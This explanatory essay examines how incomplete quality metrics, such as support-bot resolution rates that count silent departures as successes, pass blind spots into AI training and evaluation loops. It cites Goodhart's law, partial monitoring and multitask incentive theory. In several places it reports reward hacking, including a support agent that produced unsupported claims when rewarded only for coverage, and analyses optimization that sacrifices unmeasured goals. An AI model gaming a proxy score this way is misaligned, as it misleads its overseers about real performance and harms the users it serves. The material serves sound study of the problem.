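# How incomplete quality metrics pass their blind spots on to the AI systems they are used to improve

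## Goals, signals and metrics in the improvement of AI systems

A quality metric is a number that people use to judge how well a system does its job. For a customer-support chatbot, it might be the share of conversations that end without a human stepping in; for a coding assistant, the share of test tasks it completes. Teams that build AI systems track these metrics, change the system, and keep the changes that raise them. This often works. But if the metric leaves out some kind of failure, nobody gets credit for fixing it, and the team can't tell from the metric alone whether it has become more common.

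### From outcome to metric

The outcome is what people want the system to achieve in the world, such as solving a customer's problem. A signal is anything the system or its operator records about the system's performance, such as a rating, a click, a test result or a complaint. A metric is a number computed from signals and used to judge quality. A metric is a proxy when it takes the place of an outcome that nobody measures directly.

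Information can be lost at both steps. Between outcome and signal, a customer whose problem persists may close the window and leave the same log as a satisfied customer. Between signal and metric, somebody has to decide which records count and what to divide by. For example, Intercom calculates a "resolution rate" for its support assistant, Fin, by dividing the number of conversations Fin resolved by the number in which it was involved. Intercom used to include conversations in which Fin was active but never had the opportunity to answer, and later removed them from the total. This raises the rate even if Fin resolves the same conversations with the same answers. Intercom had a sensible reason for the change, since the old total made Fin's performance harder to read, and anyone who still has the logs can compute the rate either way. But no formula can distinguish the dissatisfied customer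 who closed the window from the satisfied one, because the log doesn't record whether the problem was solved.

### A support assistant with two success rates

A hypothetical support assistant handles 10,000 conversations a month and solves the customer's problem in 7,000 of them. In the 3,000 where it fails, 1,200 customers ask for a human and 1,800 leave without saying anything more. The company's dashboard counts every conversation that isn't handed over to a human as resolved.

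| What happens | Conversations | Did the assistant solve the problem? | Dashboard entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer gets a working answer | 7,000 | Yes | Resolved |
| Customer asks for a human | 1,200 | No | Handed over |
| Customer leaves without a word | 1,800 | No | Resolved |

The dashboard therefore shows 8,800 of 10,000 conversations as resolved, or 88%, while the true figure is 70%. Silent departures account for the whole 18-percentage-point gap, so roughly one in five conversations marked "resolved" is a failure.

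The numbers are made up, but some commercial products use a similar counting rule. Under Intercom's pricing rules for Fin, a resolution is "confirmed" if the customer says the answer helped and "assumed" if the customer leaves without requesting further assistance; 24 hours of silence is enough. Intercom charges $0.99 for either kind, and according to its help page, a frustrated customer who just leaves counts as an assumed resolution. At that price, the company in the example would pay $1,782 a month for its 1,800 silent failures. Intercom cancels the charge if the customer later returns to the same conversation for more help, and if Fin detects frustration, it hands the customer to a human at no charge. Neither provision covers a customer who gives up politely or phones instead.

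Microsoft has a similar rule for assistants built with its Copilot Studio software, under which a session that reaches its closing stage and then times out can count as resolved. Microsoft's *Analyze conversational agent effectiveness* describes a separate report that at least splits resolved sessions into "confirmed" and "implied", so that a manager can see how many were counted as resolved because the user did not reply.

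The industry knows about the problem. Fin's *AI Resolution Rate*, a marketing page, warns buyers about "containment rate", the share of conversations that never reach a human, because a customer who gets a vague answer and leaves counts as contained. It instead recommends resolution rate as the measure of whether the problem was "genuinely solved". Under Intercom's own counting rule, though, that customer would normally count as an assumed resolution. Intercom's *Where chatbots stop, Fin keeps going* says Fin resolves 76% of conversations on average. If that figure follows the published rule, it includes an unknown number of conversations that customers left without a solution.

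It is hard to tell from the vendors' side how large the unknown number is in practice. In *Fin's flawed resolution assumption*, a post on Intercom's customer forum, bosbeest (2025) checked four weeks of support tickets by hand. Fin had taken part in 40 of them and marked 16 as resolved, but in the poster's judgement it had not solved 9 of those 16. That gives a resolution rate of 17.5% (7 of 40), compared with 40% on the dashboard. The post gives 12.5%, which doesn't follow from its counts. Sixteen conversations from one annoyed customer are no basis for an estimate, and part of the complaint concerned tickets where a colleague had answered after Fin. The post does show that a customer can review the tickets marked as resolved and find many that weren't.

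### The improvement loop

A wrong number on a dashboard matters more because teams repeatedly act on it instead of only looking at it. They record signals, compute a metric, change the system, keep the change if the metric rises, and start recording again. This cycle is the improvement loop, which engineers often call a "data flywheel".

*Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a pipeline at Airbnb for improving a system that uses a language model to draft replies for human support staff. When a customer writes in, the system retrieves relevant documents and shows the staff member two candidate replies. She marks which she prefers, records whether she used it and why, scores the documents the model relied on, and flags any relevant document that was missing. Fixed rules and an AI judge (a model that grades other models' output and, in this case, the staff's annotations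 too) then filter out unreliable records. The pipeline uses the remaining records to retrain the models that retrieve documents, rank them and write replies. It tests the new versions on a prepared set of cases and returns them to service, where the staff evaluate their output again.

Airbnb tried this with 40 staff members and more than 5,000 support cases. Updates had taken three months when annotation was done separately in spreadsheets, and the new loop cut that to weeks. The helpfulness score on the team's test set rose from 0.658 to 0.713, and staff adopted the drafts more often. But all four signals come from the staff member's judgement of the draft and the documents behind it, and none records whether the customer's problem was solved. A reply that staff like but that doesn't help the customer goes into the next training round as a good example, and a faster loop repeats such errors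 more often, along with the team's good judgements.

Other loops rely on user feedback. NVInfo AI, the assistant described in *Adaptive Data Flywheel* (2025), logs its conversations and lets users click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down and add a reason. If a user clicks neither, the conversation is logged without a user rating. The developers also use an AI judge, which gave the starting version 4.2 out of 5 for correctness on a fixed set of questions.

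### Five places where a metric steers the system

A metric enters this loop at several points, all of which can occur in a single project. In *Learning from Unreliable Operator References*, Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues (2026) describe a support agent they built at the company T-Tech to answer questions about a referral programme. Their main measure of success, which they call automation, is the share of conversations closed without a human operator. This is the dashboard rule from the example above. Because closure "does not necessarily mean resolution", as they write, they track repeat contact separately.

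Training is where the metric acts most directly. In reinforcement learning, a model produces an answer, a scoring program gives the answer a number, and the training procedure adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The cycle repeats many thousands of times. Nobody has to show the model a correct answer; it learns from the score, known as the reward signal, and from nothing else. T-Tech's team used a variant in which the model writes several answers to the same request and the procedure favours those that beat the group's average. The core of their reward was

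p × (0.3 + 0.7c)

where p is the share of the answer's factual claims that the evidence it looked up supports, and c measures how many of the facts in a human operator's reply the answer also covers, counting only facts the agent could have verified. An answer with perfect support and no coverage earns 0.3. One with full coverage but support for only half its claims earns 0.5. Further terms reward the agent for consulting the right documents and penalise it for breaking rules or running on too long.

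The agent did what it was rewarded for at the expense of qualities the score left out. When Stoianov and colleagues rewarded coverage alone, an AI judge flagged 76.7% of the agent's text answers for hallucination, which here means unsupported or distorted claims and breaches of the response rules. When they rewarded support alone, that figure fell to 24.8%, but the share of responses that addressed what the customer needed also fell, from 86.8% to 61.8%.

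A metric can also shape a model without any reward, through the choice of training data. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate a collection of examples, so whoever filters the collection decides what the model imitates. At Airbnb, the filter removed 34.5% of the examples before the reply-writing model trained on the rest. The *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a stronger form of this for an agent that operates graphical computer interfaces. In each cycle, the latest model generates new records of itself doing tasks, and a filter sorts them into the training stages of its successor. The developers expect better models to produce better data, which in turn produces better models. This holds if the filter can tell good task records from bad ones, but where it cannot, the successor learns from the bad records that the filter let through.

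Before release, developers evaluate a model offline by running it on a fixed set of tasks and comparing its scores with those of other versions. This takes few resources, can be repeated, and exposes no customers to a bad candidate. T-Tech's test set held 500 real conversations. The final agent had 8.6% of its text answers flagged for hallucination, compared with 13.6% for a version trained by imitation, and the team chose candidates partly on such figures. The team sampled the 500 at random from conversations that the old bot had failed to close and a human operator had then handled. This is a reasonable way to find hard cases, but it excludes customers who gave up on the old bot without asking for an operator. In the support example, a test set drawn this way would contain some of the 1,200 but none of the 1,800.

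Offline scores can also favor a version that does worse with live customers. One version of the T-Tech agent had learned to match the operators' standard phrasing. When the two were compared on how well replies followed the operators' templates, it beat the final version in 74.2% of decided comparisons. With live customers, however, it closed 78.6% of conversations, while the final version closed 84.4%.

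Finding that out required an A/B test, in which the operator randomly assigns users to two or more versions of a system over the same period and compares the recorded signals. Because the assignment is random, a difference too large to be due to chance must come from the versions. In T-Tech's main test, with about 17,500 conversations in each group, the new agent raised the share closed without a human from 63.3% to 80.8%. On its own, this result is ambiguous in the same way as the 88%. Random assignment makes the comparison fair, but users who leave without saying anything still count as successes in both groups.

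The team's two other checks together make it likely that the service improved. Repeat contact within 48 hours fell from 34.1% to 28.9%, whereas it should have risen if the extra closures had come mostly from customers who gave up and tried again. This measure does not capture customers who gave up for good. Expert reviewers found at least one error in 9.3% of the new agent's conversations that they read, compared with 25.9% for the old bot.

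After release, the same numbers go on a monitoring dashboard, and what people notice there influences the next round. T-Tech's stated aim was to raise automation while keeping critical errors below 5% of the conversation segments that human assessors read. The assessors' findings also went back into training. The team derived 14 yes-or-no checks from a review of 674 answers and built ten of the checks into the reward. The 14 checks covered mistakes such as confusing the customer who sent an invitation with the friend who received it. The model can therefore learn to avoid errors that a reader catches. If the team had monitored only closures, that confusion would have affected the reward only if it led customers to ask for an operator.

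### Older statements of the problem

Long before chatbots existed, people noticed that measures can mislead those who manage by them. Several sayings about this are often treated as one, and most concern what happens when people use a measure as a target or for control. The British economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975, about monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. He was describing a relationship between two quantities that held while economists only observed it but broke down when the authorities tried to use it to guide policy. The most quoted version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's 1997 paper on audit in British universities. It is broader than Goodhart's and does not mention statistical regularities.

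According to Campbell's law, which the American psychologist Donald Campbell formulated in several versions from 1969 on, the more a society uses a number to make decisions, the more people will corrupt the number and the more the number will distort the activity it is supposed to monitor. One of his examples was a teaching experiment in Texarkana that paid contractors according to their pupils' gains on a test. The contractors taught the answers to questions on the test, so the scores stopped measuring what the pupils knew and the lessons got worse.

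The "McNamara fallacy" is the mistake of treating what is not measured as if it did not matter. Daniel Yankelovich coined the phrase in 1971, in a speech to sales executives, naming it after Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary who ran much of the Vietnam War by statistics. Yankelovich described four steps: measure what is easy to measure, disregard the rest or give it an arbitrary value, presume that the rest is unimportant, and finally deny that it exists. This can happen even when no one cheats or is under pressure to improve the number. In one story, an Air Force general told McNamara that his list of war metrics lacked an "x-factor", the feelings of ordinary rural Vietnamese. McNamara pencilled it in, then rubbed it out because he could not measure it.

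The support dashboard has Yankelovich's problem on its first day. Its figure is 18 points too high before anyone has tried to raise it, because the log has no entry for customers who leave with their problem unsolved. Goodhart's and Campbell's problems can also arise once the team starts trying to raise the figure.

Surrogation, a term from research on management accounting, is the tendency of managers to act as though a measure were the thing it stands for, so that "customer satisfaction" comes to mean the survey score. Willie Choi, Gary Hecht and Bill Tayler, who introduced the term in 2012, found that paying managers by the measure made the tendency worse and that it persisted when the incentive was gone. In a later study, showing managers a measure was enough to produce it. Surrogation can accompany either kind of problem, but it is particularly awkward with the unmeasured kind, because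 a manager who reads "88% resolved" as "88% of problems solved" sees no reason to look for 1,800 people who never complained.

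## What a blind spot is and why improvement work inherits it

A record has a blind spot when two situations with different outcomes leave the same entries in it, such as when a satisfied customer and a dissatisfied one both close the chat window.

Let s be a state of the world, G(s) the outcome in that state, and R(s) everything the operator records about that state. The record has a blind spot if two states s and t have G(s) ≠ G(t) but R(s) = R(t). The team computes its metric M from the record, so M(s) = f(R(s)) for some formula f. It follows that M(s) = M(t) whichever formula the team picks.

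The phrase "everything the operator records" in the definition separates blind spots from defects in the metric alone. If a dashboard ignores a column in the log, a better formula can include it, but removing a blind spot requires a new signal. The company could remove most of the blind spot in this example by phoning customers a week later to ask whether the problem was gone.

### Kerr's insurance clerks

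*On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B* (Kerr, 1995), an update of a 1975 article, describes a good test case for the definition. A large insurance company wanted its clerks to pay surgical claims accurately, and it measured accuracy by counting returned checks and letters of complaint. Policyholders who were paid too little complained loudly, but those who were paid too much often kept quiet. The physician's statement often left it unclear which of two operations the patient had had, and the two carried different benefits. A clerk could write to ask, but the company also tracked the percentage of claims paid within two days. New clerks soon learned the informal rule "When in doubt, pay it out!"

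The company loses money on an overpayment but not on a correct payment. If the recipient keeps quiet, both leave the same record, with no returned check and no letter, so unreported overpayments are in a blind spot. Underpayments that people complained about are outside it, as are overpayments that honest customers sent back. The company's books presumably showed how much it had paid on each claim, but not which operation the surgeon had performed, which was the fact needed to recognize an overpayment. Clerks had to write a letter to find out, and the two-day standard discouraged them from doing so.

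Nearly all the clerks got a 4% annual raise, at most two per section got 5%, and gross negligence still earned 3%. With only one percentage point at stake, Kerr writes, employees tended to ignore the informal rule to overpay. In his 1995 text he writes that the pay scheme made the situation "even worse", whereas in the 1975 original he wrote the reverse. The original fits his details better, since clerks who ignore a rule to overpay presumably overpay less. The complaint count has the same blind spot at any level of pay, though incentives affect how far people's behavior shifts toward errors the count misses.

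Boettger and Greer (1994) replied to Kerr in *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B* that organizations often have to serve two contradictory goals at once, and that seemingly inconsistent rewards can help them do it. An insurer could reasonably accept some overpayment to settle claims quickly. But to judge whether that is worthwhile, it has to know roughly how much it overpays, and it can't learn that from complaints.

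### The inheritance argument

The argument that improvement work inherits a blind spot has two premises.

1. The team chooses changes from the record alone.
2. Some different outcomes leave the same record.

The team's choices therefore cannot depend on the difference between those outcomes, however much data of the same kind it gathers. If two versions of the support assistant produce the same logs, the team rates them the same, even if one solves far more problems.

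More data gives the team a more precise estimate of how often customers don't ask for a human, but not of the true success rate. The dashboard's 88% has a margin of error of about 0.6 percentage points with 10,000 conversations and about 0.06 with a million. In either case, the true success rate could still be anywhere between 0 and 88%, because the log shows the outcome only for the 12% of conversations that customers handed over to a human.

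Outcomes the metric doesn't measure can still get better or worse from one version to the next, but the team isn't selecting for either change.

Partial monitoring, a branch of machine learning theory, studies learners that may not observe their own losses. In *Exploration by Optimisation in Partial Monitoring* (Lattimore and Szepesvári, 2019), the learner picks an action in each round while the state of the world is hidden. One table gives the loss for each action and state, and another gives the signal. The learner knows both tables but observes only the signal. Its regret is its total loss minus that of the best single action in hindsight.

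Every finite game of this kind falls into one of four classes, depending on how the best possible learner's worst-case regret grows with the number of rounds, n. In "trivial" games, one action is always best and the regret is zero. The regret grows like √n in "easy" games and like n^(2/3) in "hard" games, so the average regret per round shrinks toward zero in both. In "hopeless" games, the regret grows in proportion to n, so the average does not shrink toward zero however many rounds are played.

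Leaving trivial games aside, a game escapes the hopeless class if the learner can reconstruct differences in loss from the signals. For any two actions a and b that can be best at the same time, there has to be a function w such that, in every hidden state x,

L(a,x) − L(b,x) = Σ w(c, Φ(c,x)), summed over all actions c

where L is the loss and Φ is the signal. *An Adaptive Algorithm for Finite Stochastic Partial Monitoring* (2012) credits Piccolboni and Schindelhauer with showing in 2001 that regret grows linearly when this condition fails.

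In Lattimore and Szepesvári's example, a learner guesses which way a coin has landed, loses 1 for a wrong guess and nothing for a right one, and never finds out which it was. If the coin always lands the same way, a learner who can only guess loses about 5,000 of 10,000 rounds, while someone who always guessed the right side would lose none. Now suppose the learner can also pay a fee to look at the coin. If the fee is 1/4, the game becomes easy, with regret on the order of √10,000, or 100. If the fee is above 1/2, looking is worthwhile only for the information, but by the same classification the game is still only hard, with regret on the order of 460 (both figures leave out constants).

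Taking an action only to gain information resembles a random audit, in which a team checks the real outcomes of randomly chosen cases. The audit costs money and doesn't improve any answer by itself, but it can supply the missing signal. A better learning rule can't replace that signal. *Efficient contextual partial monitoring with general function approximation* (2026) omits hopeless games, where the available feedback is too limited for any learning rule to succeed, because they are "not interesting from an algorithm design perspective".

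These are worst-case results, and a real team may do better. The condition also concerns only differences between actions. If every version of the support assistant had the same 1,800 silent failures, the dashboard would score each version 18 points too high but still rank them correctly. The ranking can be wrong only when versions differ in how many silent failures they have.

### Two changes to the support assistant

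Suppose the support team can release only one of two changes. Change A improves the assistant's answers enough to solve 300 of the 1,200 cases in which customers now ask for a human. Change B moves the "talk to a person" button behind two menus, and 600 customers who would have asked for a human give up.

| | Before | Change A | Change B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem solved | 7,000 | 7,300 | 7,000 |
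| Handed over to a human | 1,200 | 900 | 600 |
| Left without a word, unsolved | 1,800 | 1,800 | 2,400 |
| Dashboard metric | 88% | 91% | 94% |
| True success rate | 70% | 73% | 70% |
| Share of failures the team can see | 40% | 33% | 20% |

The team keeps B because it raises the metric by six points, while A raises it by only three. But B solves no problems. The metric rises as much when 100 handovers turn into silent departures as when 100 problems are solved, so the choice depends on which is easier to produce. If A had solved 700 cases, the team would have kept A.

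This can happen without anyone intending it. A designer may think the screen looks tidier without the button. An A/B test would also confirm the result, since B does raise the number the team is testing.

B also makes the next round of work less useful. If the team then fixes every failure it can see, the dashboard shows 100% in both cases, but the true success rate reaches 82% if the team started with A and 76% if it started with B.

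B looks even worse if we count the problems solved by the whole service, including human staff. If staff solve every case that reaches them, the service solved 8,200 problems before either change. After A, it still solves 8,200, with 300 fewer left for staff. After B, it solves 7,600.

### Three objections

Teams often don't work from the record alone, contrary to premise 1. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) gives a causal diagram that helps identify what people know and a model doesn't. It separates the outcome that decision makers care about, Y\*, from its recorded proxy, Y. A model makes its predictions from recorded facts X. Human experts also use context Z that the model never gets, such as a test result that arrives during an examination or what a family tells a social worker on the phone. The human and the model together produce a decision D, which may change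 both Y and Y\*.

Support staff have this kind of knowledge too. Someone who spends her day on the phone with customers who couldn't find the button could have warned the team about B. But she can prevent such mistakes only if she learns about the hidden failures and has a say in what the company releases. She never hears from customers who give up without contacting anyone. In reinforcement learning, the score is used to update the model without anyone like her reviewing the change first. Even when staff do object, managers may trust the metric over them. Guerdan and colleagues warn that organizations may keep pressing experts to rely on flawed models. They also found no experiment that distinguished justified skepticism about a model that predicts the wrong thing from general distrust of algorithms, so a manager has little evidence about when to side with the staff.

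Another objection is that a fix for visible failures may also reduce invisible ones. This is compatible with both premises and the conclusion. It counts only against a further inference, which is easy to make, that outcomes the team isn't selecting for won't improve. The objection holds when visible and invisible failures have the same cause. If a wrong help article leads some customers to ask for a human and others to leave, correcting the article helps both groups. Suppose Change A solves a quarter of the silent failures along with a quarter of the handovers. The true success rate then rises to 77.5% instead of 73%. The dashboard shows 91% in both cases, because it already counted the silent failures as resolved, so the team gets the extra improvement but can't detect it from the dashboard.

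*Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) provides some evidence of such a general improvement. Potts and Sudhof had an AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, label 100,000 English conversations with ChatGPT from 2023 and 2024, whose users had agreed to publication in return for free access. It labeled 62,557 of them as failures. In 79% of these the user gave no overt sign that anything was wrong, in 12% the failure was visible, and the other 9% were mixed. When Potts and Sudhof gave 2,000 of the users' requests to newer models, the answers failed considerably less often. Since most of the original failures had drawn no complaint, the newer models probably did better on many of those too. But developers learn from much more than user complaints, so this doesn't show that fixing visible failures caused the improvement.

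Potts and Sudhof also report that most of the newer models' failures remained invisible. This result is close to automatic, because the test consisted of single requests with no reply from the user, who therefore had no chance to complain. The same thing inflates the 79%, since 63% of the original conversations had only one user message. In longer conversations the invisible share was 50%. (In the support example it is 60%.)

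The remaining objection denies premise 2 by claiming that a team may be able to predict unseen outcomes from the record. Two conversations that both end in silence usually differ in other ways. For example, a customer who rephrased the same question three times before leaving probably didn't get an answer. If the full log contains such differences, the blind spot is only in the metric, not in the record.

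Potts and Sudhof's labels depend on differences of this kind. Their most common type of invisible failure is "the walkaway". *A paradox of AI fluency* (2026) reprints their definition, under which an annotator should look for an unmet goal, a last answer that doesn't fully meet the need, and no further message from the user. A program can apply that test to a log without asking the user anything.

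It is hard to know whether the prediction is right. In the procedure Potts and Sudhof adopted, their two AI annotators agreed on 94% of cases, which shows that the labels are consistent but not that the users would have agreed with them. Only 10 conversations landed in "the mystery failure", their category for failures without any overt or implicit signal. That small number doesn't support their suggestion that the method has few blind spots, because the annotator that assigned these labels saw only a short report of the signals that three AI models, itself among them, had found in each conversation. A failure that set off no signals would most likely have passed as a success.

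Guerdan and colleagues explain why this problem is hard to avoid by separating two models. The prediction model estimates the label from recorded facts, and the measurement model relates the label to the outcome people care about. A team can learn the prediction model from past data and test it on held-back cases. The measurement model has to come from assumptions or outside evidence, because the data doesn't include the outcome itself. High accuracy on held-back cases therefore shows only that the prediction model predicts the label well.

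If several proxies are available, a team can partly check for blind spots by training a model to predict one proxy and seeing whether it also predicts the others. In child welfare, the proxies might include confirmed abuse, a new referral, placement in foster care and a hospital stay. Agreement is weak evidence unless the proxies miss different things. Handover requests and thumbs-down clicks, for example, both depend on a customer who bothers to react, so they may agree while missing customers who leave without doing either.

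### Four kinds of gap

Sometimes the record includes the case but lacks the attribute that matters. Airbnb's loop records whether staff used a draft reply and whether they preferred it, but not whether the customer's problem went away. Kerr's insurer had a file for every claim but didn't reliably know which operation it was paying for. Guerdan and colleagues call a systematic difference between the proxy and the outcome "outcome measurement error". Their example is courts that use re-arrest as a proxy for reoffending. To find such gaps, they recommend a thought experiment that Chouldechova and colleagues call the Oracle Test, which involves imagining a model that predicts the proxy perfectly and asking what worries remain. If a support dashboard always read 100%, we still wouldn't know whether anybody had been helped. Leaving out an attribute can also cause harm when a system optimizes what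 is left, and *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) points to a formal result by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell on how severe that harm can be.

In other situations, the whole case is missing. Customers who see a chat window but phone instead never enter the chat log. A court can observe re-arrest before trial only among defendants whom a judge released, a problem known as selective labels. Guerdan and colleagues distinguish this from selection bias, in which past decisions favored some groups, so the missing people differ systematically from the recorded ones. The problem is worse when an unrecorded factor influenced both the decision and the outcome, which is called confounding. A judge may have detained a defendant because of how he behaved in court, and that behavior may also be related to what he would have done if released. Statistical corrections that rely on recorded facts can't fully fix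 this.

An outcome can also arrive after the measuring window has closed. Intercom counts an assumed resolution after 24 hours of silence, but a customer may need a week to notice that a promised refund hasn't come. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes short-term, measurable outcomes from the longer-term ones a program is meant to serve. One of its examples is a data-driven advising program at Georgia State University that raised graduation rates by 7 percentage points in a six-year randomized trial. A team that revised the program every term would have had to rely on an earlier measure, such as course grades.

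Finally, every case may be graded on the right question and in time, but by a grader who makes the same mistakes as the system. If the assistant and its reviewer both consult an outdated refund policy, the reviewer will approve the wrong answer. A second clerk at Kerr's insurer who checked payments against the same unclear statements would have been no better at telling which were too high. AI judges are likely to have this problem when they resemble the models they grade. More grading by the same judge won't help, but a grader with a different source of information might.

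Guerdan and colleagues list one more source of bias, intervention effects, which can affect any of these gaps. A decision can change both the outcome and its proxy, sometimes in opposite directions. Enrolling a patient in a treatment program can improve her health while raising her medical costs, so a team that uses low cost as a proxy for good health would count the program as a failure. Their framework covers predictions that support human decisions and leaves out text generation and reinforcement learning, so applying it to chatbots is an extension. Even within the framework's intended field, researchers often assume these problems don't exist. Guerdan and colleagues found that 66 of 72 experiments on people making decisions with AI predictions treated the recorded label as the true outcome.

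### Noise, overfitting, shift and reward hacking

Other problems can make a metric misleading, but they need different fixes. Random noise, for example, pushes individual records up or down by chance, and it averages out as data accumulates. More data won't correct for the 1,800 silent failures, because the dashboard counts every one of them as a success.

Overfitting means tuning a model to the peculiarities of the cases it was trained or tested on. Testing the model on fresh cases drawn in the same way will expose overfitting, but it won't expose a blind spot if the team records those cases with the same signals.

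Distribution shift means that the cases a system is used on differ from those its developers tested. The resulting failures can be severe yet easy to detect for anyone who compares predictions with outcomes. Liu and colleagues cite the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used hospital warning system that missed 67% of patients with sepsis in outside tests while raising alerts on 18% of all hospitalized patients. Researchers could count the misses, whatever their cause, because they knew which patients had sepsis.

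In reward hacking, a system raises its score in a way its designers did not intend and would not accept. A blind spot is a property of the record and exists even if nobody exploits it. Reward hacking can also happen without a blind spot. When T-Tech rewarded its agent only for covering the facts in the operator's reply, the agent produced many unsupported claims. The reward didn't account for these claims, but they were in the recorded text, and the team's AI judge found them there.

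### Where blind spots fit in Goodhart's law

In a Goodhart effect, as *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines it, optimization causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse. The dashboard's original 18-point error isn't a Goodhart effect by this definition, because it existed before any optimization. Change A isn't one either, because the metric and the true rate both rose by three points. The paper describes a regulator who cares about a goal G(s) but can act only on a metric M(s), for instance by allowing only states that score above some threshold. It distinguishes four ways this can go wrong.

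In the regressional variant, the metric is the goal plus random noise, so choosing high scores also selects for noise that happens to raise the score. If goal and noise are independent, bell-shaped and equally spread out, a candidate that scores 10 points above average is on average only 5 points above average on the goal. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this as seemingly the easiest form to overcome, because one can use Bayes' rule to discount high scores. But the right discount depends on the size of the noise, and a team can't estimate the size of an error that never shows up in its data. Manheim and Garrabrant's closest match to a missing attribute, an "ignored additional cause," belongs partly to this variant. In this case, several factors determine the goal, but the metric relates to only some of them. The ignored factor just adds noise if it behaves like the error the regulator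 expected, and otherwise produces the extremal variant.

The extremal variant occurs when selection pushes the system into a region where the old relationship between measure and goal no longer holds. One of their examples is an instrument that reads too low once the wind exceeds what it was built for. If the needle sticks at its maximum, a gale and a hurricane produce the same reading, so the blind spot appears only in storms. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that whether heavy optimization is useless or harmful depends on how often very large gaps between goal and measure occur.

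In the causal variant, the regulator's own action breaks the link between the metric and the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a hypothetical example in which informative answers tend to be long, so a model that scores answers may learn to reward length. Selecting for its score then produces longer answers that are no better. Change B is also a causal case. An unsolved problem leads a customer to ask for a human, and that request leads to an entry in the log. B interferes with the request. Manheim and Garrabrant call this an intermediary intervention and note that it can raise the metric without necessarily affecting the goal.

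The adversarial variant involves another party with its own aims. Their standard example is the story, possibly untrue, that British authorities in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras and people started breeding them. In their simple model of such a case, the other party finds a cause of the metric that the regulator hadn't observed, or had assumed was constant, and changes it. Change B would fit this variant if the company had paid a contractor for each resolved conversation and the contractor had moved the button. The log of customer conversations would look the same as if the company's own designer had moved the button to tidy the screen.

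## When raising the metric lowers the outcome

A blind spot on its own only leaves some failures unfixed. If the support team's changes don't affect the 1,800 silent departures, customers still benefit from whatever else the team improves. Customers end up worse off as the metric rises only if the same changes also damage something the metric leaves out, and the damage outweighs the improvement. This can happen when the measured and unmeasured parts of the service depend on the same limited resource, such as staff time, screen space or the length of an answer.

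### Splitting 100 units of effort

Suppose a support team divides 100 units of effort between quick answers to common questions, which the metric covers, and careful work on unusual ones, which it doesn't. If *a* and *b* are the units spent on each, the true value of the service is √*a* + √*b*, while the metric is only √*a*. Each extra unit of effort on either task adds less value than the one before.

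| a | b | Metric | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 4.5 | 13.4 |
| 50 | 50 | 7.1 | 14.1 |
| 80 | 20 | 8.9 | 13.4 |
| 99 | 1 | 9.9 | 10.9 |
| 100 | 0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |

A team that starts at a = 20 and follows the metric helps customers at first, because it had been neglecting common questions. The value to customers peaks at a = 50. By a = 80 the whole gain is lost, and beyond that the value is lower than at the start. The last unit lowers the value by 0.95, more than the 30 units from a = 50 to a = 80 combined (0.73). The metric rises at every step, so the team can't use it to find the peak.

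With the same metric and the same loop, a team that starts at a = 50 lowers the value from its first step. Slack also matters. If a team spends only 20 units on each task and leaves 60 idle, the value is 8.9. Even putting all 100 units into a, the worst way to use them, would raise it to 10.

### Paying for one task out of several

Economists had already studied this trade-off in the design of workers' pay. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with a dispute about paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents preferred a fixed salary because they expected teachers to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favor of the basic skills on the test.

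In the model, a worker chooses how much effort t to put into each task, at a personal cost C(t), and the employer receives a benefit B(t). The employer sees only noisy signals x of that effort and pays a wage αᵀx + β, where α sets how strongly pay responds to each signal. The best contract of this kind maximizes

B(t) − C(t) − ½ r αᵀΣα

given that the worker picks the effort that suits her own interests. Here r is her aversion to risk and Σ describes the noise in the signals. The last term is the cost of making her income depend on luck.

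If a worker cares only about how much effort she makes in total, not how she divides it among tasks, raising the incentive pay for one task draws her attention away from the others. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that the harder it is to measure one task, the weaker the incentives should be for tasks that compete with it for her attention. A fixed wage can be the best contract even when the employer can measure one of the tasks well. So opponents of paying teachers by test scores could be right even if the tests measured basic skills perfectly.

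A fixed wage makes sense only if people do useful work without an incentive. A language model starts reinforcement learning with whatever habits its earlier training gave it, and the closest equivalent of tying pay less tightly to measured performance is to train the model less hard against the score.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest splitting the work into two jobs, one with strong incentives for the easily measured tasks and one with weak incentives for the rest. A support company could judge an assistant by its resolution rate on password resets and give billing disputes to staff who have no such target. This works only if the tasks can be separated, and a customer may well raise both in one conversation.

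### Two theorems about leaving things out

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) study a machine that optimizes an incomplete metric without limit. A state of the world s has L attributes that people care about. Their utility U(s) is continuous and rises with every attribute. A state is feasible if C(s) ≤ 0, where C also rises with every attribute because they all draw on a shared resource. Each attribute i has a minimum, written mᵢ here. The metric depends on only J < L of the attributes and rises with each of them. The machine changes the state gradually, keeping it feasible throughout, until the metric approaches its highest feasible value.

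**Theorem 1.** If the state settles at some s\*, then s\*ₖ = mₖ for every attribute k that the metric leaves out.

When the state settles, every omitted attribute is at its minimum, because otherwise the machine could lower one slightly, spend the freed resource on a measured attribute and raise the metric. In the effort example, this means b ends at zero.

That may be tolerable, since the minimum of an attribute isn't necessarily terrible. Theorem 2 addresses how bad the outcome can get. Its condition is that for every utility level u, the set of states with C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u is compact (closed and bounded). Roughly, if you push the world far enough in any direction, it becomes either impossible or worse than u.

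**Theorem 2.** This condition holds if and only if, for every utility level u, every incomplete metric of the kind described, and every attribute k that the metric omits, there is a number B such that whenever mₖ < B, full optimization ends with utility at or below u.

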